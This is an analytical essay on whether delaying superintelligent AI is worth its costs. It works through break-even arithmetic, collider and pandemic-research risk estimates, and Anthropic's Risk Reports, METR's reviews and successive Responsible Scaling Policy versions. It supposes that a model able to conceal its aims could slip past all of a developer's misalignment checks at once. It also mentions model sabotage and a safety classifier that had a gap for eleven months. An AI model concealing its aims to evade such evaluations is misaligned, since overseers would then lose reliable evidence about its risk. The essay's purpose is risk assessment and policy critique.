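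Bostrom's paper dismayed the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and everything people care about besides their own well-being, and never mentions consent. He suspects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life.

A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a slim hope of immortality. This is a serious problem for the 97% figure. If people in 1900 had been offered a 4% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 96% chance of extinction, Bostrom's calculation would have favored accepting, and almost certainly nobody alive today would have been born.

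Bostrom replied that he regards the interests of existing people as only one part of ethics, but one worth studying separately. He added that governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about people who might live in the distant future. Both points are fair, and he says in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. But readers may remember the conclusion better than the caveats. Within days, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", although he added that slowing down might make sense at the very end.

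Jones and Bostrom both expect people to disagree about the gamble even if they agree on the facts. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from growth than rich people, and Bostrom notes that the old and the sick are least able to wait. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

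### What a year's delay has to achieve

A simpler calculation avoids most of this modelling. Suppose that AI would save 30 million lives a year, about half of those now lost, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people. Delaying AI by a year would then mean 30 million deaths it could have prevented. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 30 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.37 percentage points, so a fall from 10% to 9.6% would be enough.

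The thousand-year lifespans make building AI look far better than never building it, but they barely affect whether to build it this year or next. If AI would let everyone live for 1,400 years, a person who dies during the delay loses those years, but so does a person who dies in a catastrophe that the delay would have prevented. The extra years therefore increase the losses from delaying and from not delaying in the same proportion.

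If the alternative to going on is to build the same thing later, most of the benefits are still available, and waiting loses only those that would have come in the meantime. People who defend going on often overlook this and treat never building as the alternative.

The break-even point moves with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Lives lost in a year's delay | Lives at stake in a catastrophe | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) |
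|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30 million | 8.2 billion | 0.37 |
| AI would prevent every death | 62 million | 8.2 billion | 0.76 |
| Only a 50% chance that AI brings the benefits | 15 million | 8.2 billion | 0.18 |
| A year's delay to AI holds up medicine by only three months | 7.5 million | 8.2 billion | 0.09 |
| 100 billion future people also count | 30 million | 108 billion | 0.03 |
| A trillion future people also count | 30 million | about 1 trillion | 0.003 |

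The three-month case is realistic if something other than a lack of ideas holds medicine back. Bostrom himself expects that AI systems just short of superintelligence would be slow to reduce death rates, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. But AI might also prevent other disasters. If it would eliminate a 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic or war that killed everyone, each year of delay would have to cut the risk from AI by another 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile.

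Counting future people has a much larger effect. Extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a delay would only make them start a little later. Bostrom made this argument himself in 2003, when he showed that even a very long delay can be worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction. (Someone who thinks that AI systems would live equally valuable lives in our place would give extinction less weight.)

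But if a trillion future people count fully, a government should let 30 million people alive today die to reduce the risk by one part in 33,000. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot base policy on reasoning that demands such extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They also think governments do not need this reasoning, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

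*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI. Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's economic output per person. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified, even if future generations count for nothing. Anyone who uses this kind of accounting to justify taking the risk should therefore also accept spending heavily to reduce it.

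The starting example makes it hard for executives who admit to a high risk to argue against delay. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.3%, a year's delay cannot be worth the lost benefits, even if it removes all the risk. At 1%, a year of safety work would have to remove more than a third of the risk. At 20%, the figure that Cruz attributed to Musk at the top of his range, removing a fiftieth would be enough. Someone who believes the risk is that high and still wants to go on at full speed must think that an extra year would achieve almost nothing or make things worse. The usual reason is that rivals would not wait, but that is the replacement argument and needs its own evidence.

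### Anthropic's cost-benefit test

Anthropic published its own version of the calculation in its *Risk Report* (February 2026), which assessed four dangers from its AI models. The company rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It rated the risks of sabotage by the models themselves and of help with making known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It judged the risk from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons to be low but very uncertain. It concluded that its work to date passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because the work keeps the company in a position to do good.

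The company listed three kinds of benefit:

- It puts extra effort into especially useful applications, such as research in the life sciences, and gives nonprofits discounts of 70–75%.
- It develops safety practices, makes them cheap enough for a competitive company to use, and publishes many of them for others to copy.
- It tells governments and the public what its models can do and how they might be dangerous.

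The few numbers in the benefits section measure activity. For example, more than 10,000 scientists had used Anthropic's tools for searching the scientific literature in the previous 28 days. Anthropic does not estimate how many lives or how much money any of this saves, and its overall verdict gives no probability of catastrophe. It also says its effect on the speed of the whole industry is hard to analyse. A reader therefore cannot tell how much risk the benefits would justify, or how far the risk would have to rise to outweigh them.

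Anthropic acknowledges that the verdict depends on the risks being low, writing that the benefits section "may become more load-bearing if and when risks rise". This is reasonable while risks are low, since even a modest benefit outweighs a negligible harm. But the risks and benefits it compares cover different periods. The risks are those of its current models, while much of the benefit lies in staying at the frontier, where the company expects its opportunities to grow as AI becomes more capable. Amodei also sees the greatest danger in more capable AI. If Anthropic counts the value of its position in a few years, it should also count the risks it will be running by then.

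At the end of the benefits section, Anthropic compares remaining a frontier company with no longer being one, and says that in the second case it would lose an opportunity that is hard to replicate. It does not consider there whether it could keep most of that opportunity while developing its models more slowly.

### Benefits that others would deliver anyway

Anthropic is more careful than many defenders of AI in one respect, because it says it counts only what it adds "beyond those of the industry as a whole". If a company's rivals would find the same cures a month later, it can claim only the lives saved in that month. At 30 million lives a year, that is 2.5 million lives, which on the figures above would justify adding about 0.03 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. A company that brings the cures forward by speeding up the whole field also leaves everyone less time to make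 AI safe.

Some of Anthropic's examples pass this test better than others. A charity that lost its discount could probably use another company's model for much of the same work. It is less clear that anyone else would have published the same safety research or described their own models' dangerous behaviour in as much detail.

### What would defeat the argument

Better evidence about delay could defeat the argument for going on at full speed. Suppose a company puts the risk at 10%. On the starting figures, it should wait if another year of safety work would remove more than about 4% of that risk. To look for signs of this, a developer could hold back a finished model for some months and measure how often it behaves dangerously before and after the extra work. A steep fall in that rate would favour waiting. The case for going on would be stronger if the rate barely changed, or if developers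 elsewhere sped up in response to the delay.

The medical benefits can also be tested. If treatments that AI helps to design take as long as others to reach patients, and death rates do not fall faster than before, the large risks in Jones's table are no longer justified. For a planner with γ of 2 or 3, assuming 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk drops from more than 25% to between 2% and 5%. The limit drops in the same way if narrower AI systems, which could not take over or kill everyone, deliver most of the cures.

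Surveys could undermine the assumptions about what people want. If most people turned down gambles like the coin toss above even after they understood the odds and the possible reward, it would be hard to claim that taking such gambles on their behalf serves their interests. A single company could not use the benefits to justify going on if rivals were about to deliver the same benefits at nearly the same time and with no less care.

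The argument also fails if the chance of catastrophe is above the limit. When γ is 2, a 10% risk is twice what Jones's planner would accept for 10% growth alone, but about a third of what the planner would accept if lifespans also doubled. To use such a limit, a company has to know whether its own risk is nearer to 1% or 30%.

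## How well can the chance of catastrophe be known?

There is no record of past AI catastrophes, so any estimate of the risk of one rests on argument. Physicists had the same difficulty when they tried to show that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth, though they had much better evidence.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999, the year before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory, newspapers asked whether it could end the world. Physicists looked most closely at the danger from strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter made partly of strange quarks. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) lists the conditions for a strangelet disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable, negatively charged lumps of it would have to be possible, and RHIC would have to make one. The lump would then have to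 survive until it came to rest, and keep fusing with ordinary nuclei until it had consumed the planet. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing.

Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, sometimes as violently as nuclei collide in RHIC. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should be gone. Brookhaven's reviewers also used its survival to put an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years. The limit ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on their assumptions about how strangelets form. A second group used the rate at which astronomers see stars explode and got a main limit of 1 in 50 million.

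Both groups at first presented these limits as ample reassurance, but Kent objected that they were not. With six billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of 120 lives, and a 1 in 100,000 chance is an expected loss of 60,000. In their first draft, Brookhaven's reviewers had even described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The second group wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but if the risk were as high as their limit allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63%.

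Kent did not think that RHIC was likely to kill anyone. An upper limit is only the largest risk consistent with what has been observed in nature, and the true risk may be far smaller, or zero. He objected that physicists chosen by the laboratory had decided for themselves what risk was acceptable, with no standard agreed beforehand. After he criticised them, Brookhaven's reviewers withdrew their reassuring remarks and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory never asked the government to reauthorise the experiment on the basis of the revised case.

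He proposed a much stricter standard. He calculated that, to match the way governments limit radiation hazards, the chance of catastrophe should be no higher than about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year, even if future generations count for nothing. The limit of 1 in 50 million over ten years is about two million times higher than that.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN switched on near Geneva in 2008, raised a similar fear about microscopic black holes. CERN's safety reviewers calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes without destroying it. This argument had a gap because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap by pointing to the survival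 of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes.

CERN's physicists did not publish a probability of catastrophe. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that in a talk at Oxford, Mangano spoke of a probability of less than 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. It is hard to be that sure of any estimate, because the arithmetic behind it may contain a mistake.

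### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain what is wrong with taking such a figure at face value. A safety report gives the chance of catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". The chance that matters is then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

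where P(X|A) means the chance of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is really 1 in 10,000. The second half of the formula gives 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. The first half adds only about 1 in a billion, so the total is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported risk.

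| Risk claimed | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.99% |

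Once the claimed risk is very small, lowering it further has almost no effect on the overall chance of catastrophe. A claim of impossibility is the extreme case, P(X|A) = 0, where X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound. When Bethe wrote that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible", he was giving the risk assuming that the physicists had understood the problem.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The background theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake. The forgotten lithium-7 in Castle Bravo was a flaw in the model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation mistake, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

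Flaws like these are common enough that 1 in 1,000 seems a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although they know that a life may depend on it. Collider safety reviewers have more time than hospital staff, and more people read their work, so their error rate is presumably lower, but probably not a million times lower.

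If an argument that puts the risk at 1 in a billion is flawed, the true risk could be much higher but hardly any lower, whereas a flawed estimate of 50% could be as far off in either direction. Although any argument might be flawed, several independent ones can together give enough reassurance. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. This is why the LHC's safety case is better than any single number suggests. For black holes to be dangerous, the collider must be able to make them, they must not evaporate, contrary to theory, and something must be wrong with the evidence from dense stars.

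The formula's weak point is the risk if the argument is flawed, which is nearly always a guess. A critic can raise it to get a frightening answer, and a defender can lower it until the correction disappears, as in the fourth row of the table. So the formula can show that a reported risk of 1 in a billion is unsupported, but not what the right figure is.

No single calculation can meet Kent's standard, because no physicist can write an argument with only a 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> chance of being wrong. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent wrote that even a one in a million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the purpose is to rule out global catastrophe. A government that adopted his limit would have to forbid the experiment, or accept that the risk would still be tiny if any argument it relied on turned out to be flawed.

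### Two estimates for the same virus

Estimates can also diverge when there are accidents to count. In December 2014, two months after the US government paused funding for experiments that make influenza more dangerous, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk of such work in the journal *mBio*. American high-containment laboratories had recorded four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Models of how influenza spreads gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the two to get a 0.01% to 0.1% chance that a laboratory doing this work for a year would cause a pandemic. Allowing for how many people might die, they estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

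Fouchier, one of the virologists behind the H5N1 ferret experiments, replied in the same journal a month later. He calculated that his research would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate is at least three million times lower than theirs.

Very little of that gap comes from the accident record. Four infections is a small number, but statistically the true rate is still likely to be between about 0.05% and 0.5%. The gap comes from what each side took the record to be about:

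- Lipsitch and Inglesby used the average for many laboratories. Fouchier argued from the conditions in his own, where staff handled infected animals inside sealed cabinets.
- None of the four infections involved a virus. Fouchier thought that they said little about influenza, while Lipsitch and Inglesby took them as a sign of how often containment fails.
- Fouchier's staff were vaccinated, had antiviral drugs to hand and would go into quarantine after an accident. He lowered the risk for such precautions, and reductions that multiply together soon produce a tiny number.

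Multiplying the precautions' chances of failure is correct only if they fail independently. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory a mild bird flu that its own staff had accidentally contaminated with H5N1. Nobody fell ill, but a single mistake like this can disable several protections at once, because a worker who thinks a sample is harmless will not take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine after spilling it.

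Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw like this in Fouchier's argument, and that if the flaw exists, his laboratory's risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 1 in 10,000 a year. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million a year, roughly 3,000 times what he claimed. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10, the risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby may well have overestimated the risk of an unusually careful laboratory, but their figure depends on far fewer assumptions.

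### What experts think about AI

AI has neither a natural precedent nor an accident rate from which to estimate the chance of catastrophe, so estimates rely on judgment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median answer was 5%, but the question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment.

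Some prominent people give much higher estimates. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two from Geoffrey Hinton, who would tell governments 10% within 20 years but actually thinks the risk is "more than 50%". It also sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, that extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with something like today's methods. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive.

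Part of the spread therefore comes from differences in what counts as a catastrophe, the deadline, and whether the estimate assumes that someone builds superintelligence. But much of it remains when people answer the same question. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to study and debate the risk for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer, but the best one it found was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

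A good forecasting record is of limited help in judging estimates of catastrophic risk. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, but the result doesn't show which group's estimate of extinction risk was more accurate.

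### How Anthropic reached "very low"

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low", both for what its own models added and for the whole industry if every developer's models and practices were like its own. It reasoned that catastrophe by this route requires AI that can do nearly all the work of researchers, which Claude Opus 4.6 could not do.

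The evidence for the middle step was thin, because the tests could no longer show what the model was unable to do. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal suite. On another, a score below 0.6 was supposed to show that a model fell short of an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought progress had been steady, but it had "low confidence in this". The remaining evidence was a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

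METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, saw the survey's questions. In its May 2026 assessment, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it listed several problems:

- The lowest answer available on the key question was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen such answers are compatible with a risk of 1% or 40%.
- Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but nobody who had given a low answer.
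- One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and expected the company to correct it.
- The survey told staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the capability in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

METR also found a gap in the argument. AI could dramatically speed up research by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction, and the speedup might be dangerous long before research was fully automated.

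METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but called the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Both are reasonable grounds, but the public use came after Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release it.

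*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second *Risk Report*, says that the risk from misaligned models went up from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its view of known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that a classifier meant to catch dangerous requests had had a gap for eleven months. The February rating therefore illustrates P(not A), because it rested on an argument with a flaw that Anthropic had not noticed.

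The August case on misalignment is a chain of claims, each given a likelihood in words. Anthropic argues, for instance, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely", and supports this with four lines of evidence that each make it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The combined strength of these four lines depends on whether they could fail together. Suppose each has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model. If they fail independently, all four miss it less than 1% of the time. If one ability, such as concealing its aims, would let a model get past all of them, the figure could be close to 30%. Anthropic's first claim is that its models probably lack strong abilities of this sort, though its list of limitations includes the possibility that they have them.

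METR reviewed this section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up their assessment as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. They had started the review before the arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which gives a METR team access similar to an employee's.

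After getting better access, METR became less sure whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, explains that much of the non-public evidence could be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to put it together. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

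Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. If a "very low" risk means 1 in 100,000, for example, the benefits Anthropic delivers can easily outweigh it, but if it means 1 in 200, a year's delay might be worth more than everything the company would deliver in that year. Cotra thinks evaluators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence.

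### When a number can bear a decision

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice. However, a rough probability can support only some decisions.

An estimate is good enough to base a decision on when every plausible value, including those that apply if the argument behind it is flawed, leads to the same choice. The tournament's estimates don't meet this standard for deciding whether to delay AI. A year's delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.37 percentage points, which is nearly all of the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% but only an eighth of the experts' 3%. Estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war are about as uncertain, and before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about the shuttle's chance of failure by a factor of about a thousand.

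The standard of proof also depends on how the estimate will be used. An institution can justify imposing a catastrophic risk only if it has good reason to think that the whole range of estimates lies below an acceptable limit. A cheap precaution is justified when a substantial part of the range lies above that limit. A laboratory that cannot tell whether its risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million has not shown that its experiment is acceptable, but it has good reason to buy better respirators.

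Rough numbers are more useful for ranking options that share the same unknowns. Lipsitch and Fouchier disagree enormously about how often a laboratory starts a pandemic, but on either man's figures an experiment is safer with a strain that cannot spread between people than with one that can, because the disputed infection rate applies equally to both. Similarly, readers can tell from Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" that it had become more worried about misalignment since February, but not whether either level was acceptable.

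Ranking options by risk becomes unreliable when they have different unknowns. To show that the world is safer with its models than with a rival's, Anthropic has to estimate the rival's risk as well as its own, and it knows much less about the rival.

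## When does a promise to stop justify starting?

An institution that cannot put a reliable number on its risk can still offer to watch for danger and hold back when it appears. This offer has some merit. Nobody could have tested safeguards for today's AI on the models of 2015, so a developer who had to prove safety before starting would never have found out what the dangers are. The institution also loses little by promising to stop if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

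### What the promise needs

Suppose a company wants to generate power by pumping water into hot rock beneath a city. Pumping can set off earthquakes, so the company promises that if its sensors record a tremor above magnitude 2, it will stop and open a valve to release the pressure. This promise justifies starting only if five things are true:

1. The trigger is observable. If traffic noise hides small tremors from the sensors, the company will keep pumping because it has noticed nothing.
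2. The warning comes before the harm, with enough time to respond. In Basel in December 2006, the operators of a real geothermal project stopped pumping after a tremor of magnitude 2.6, and one of magnitude 3.4 followed later that day.
3. The safeguard exists, or the company can build it in time. If no valve works at that depth, the company can notice the tremor and switch off the pumps, but the rock stays under pressure.
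4. The commitment holds under pressure. If stopping would ruin the company, its managers may decide that magnitude 2 was too strict and raise the limit to 3.
5. Someone else can verify it. If only the company sees the readings, residents cannot tell whether a tremor of magnitude 2.4 has already happened.

If any of the first four is missing, the promise does not prevent the earthquake. Without the fifth, the company may be safe, but the residents, who must live with the risk, have no good reason to believe it.

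Even if each requirement is likely to hold, they may not all hold together. Let r be the chance of disaster if nobody intervenes, and let p₁ to p₄ be the chances that each of the first four requirements holds, given that the ones before it do. Then

remaining risk = r × (1 − p₁p₂p₃p₄)

If r is 10% and each requirement has a 90% chance of holding, the promise works about 66% of the time, which lowers the risk from 10% to 3.4%. Starting makes the fourth requirement harder to meet, because the company acquires staff, investors and customers who would lose out if it stopped.

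### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

The best-known promise of this kind in AI is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk first published in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's original principle as "if-then". If a model became able to help make biological weapons, for example, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it understood more capable models. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said that the system implicitly required it to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to make them safe.

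The rule did affect what Anthropic built. To meet ASL-3, the company developed classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and reports that the cost was reasonable.

Meanwhile the text kept changing. The main changes, most of them from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), were these:

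| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Anthropic must argue that a model is well short of each threshold, in place of fixed tests; full assessments every six months, not three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it builds models at the current one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
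| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite; promises to delay now depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; a reminder that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Anthropic's trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Threshold for automated research revised again; at least 200 employees, no longer all regular staff, must receive the unredacted Risk Reports |

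Anthropic's policy took competitors into account before the rewrite. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. In October 2024 it added a footnote saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

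Most readers probably noticed the main text more than the footnote. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that set the threshold.

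Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the matter, and by the time they ended, more powerful models were available. The second reason was that governments had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety. The third was that a single company might be unable to build the higher safeguards. RAND, an American research institute, had described its strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, as "currently not possible".

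In the earthquake example, this is like discovering that the sensors are unreliable, the warnings may come late and nobody can build the valve. The argument for going on under a conditional safeguard has failed when a company cannot tell whether it has crossed a line and could not build the promised protection if it had. Anthropic had responded cautiously to uncertainty up to that point, adding the ASL-3 safeguards without proof that it needed them, but it rewrote the promise for the higher levels.

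Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most on AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that neither malicious insiders nor even state-backed teams could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, and that the model itself does not have dangerous goals. This amounts to a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic itself plans at that point to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' alignment, improve its search for weaknesses, and publish what it finds. It wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

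Two new kinds of document partly replace the old requirements. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets nonbinding public goals and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk.

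Normally, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. If the company's case depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk it adds to what others already create, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. If Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and defends continuing partly on the grounds that its marginal risk is small, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

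The remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A, which covers three situations. "Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Commitment | Promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
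| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' protection | Yes, until Anthropic has caught up |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these covers the case where a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the most dangerous. One such company is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment. If each competitor independently has a 70% chance of being careful enough, there is a 34% chance that all of them are with three competitors, and a 17% chance with five.

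The first commitment also has a time limit. If Anthropic is four months ahead and needs ten months to build a strong safety argument, it has to wait four months at most and may then go on without the argument.

The rewrite also reversed the burden of proof. From October 2024, Anthropic had to apply the safeguards unless it could show that a model was far enough from a threshold. Under Appendix A, the promise to delay applies only once Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. The company admits that it will often lack this information, and in those cases it is free to decide whether to delay.

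### A threshold crossed

The three commitments are worded the same way in version 3.4, which was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. But the company has repeatedly worked on the threshold for automated research.

In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.4, the threshold is reached if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Because progress compounds, if a normal year makes AI training effectively 9 times larger, a year at double the rate makes it 81 times larger. In July Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not count as crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress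 would have been far slower without AI's help.

The next few months showed how hard it is to tell when such a line has been crossed. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Zinner also traces how Anthropic's account changed in its stock-market listing filings. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had seen in current ones.

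Using forecasts was sensible, because an institution that waits for measured results will respond too late. But outsiders cannot check the decision, since the forecasts behind it are not public.

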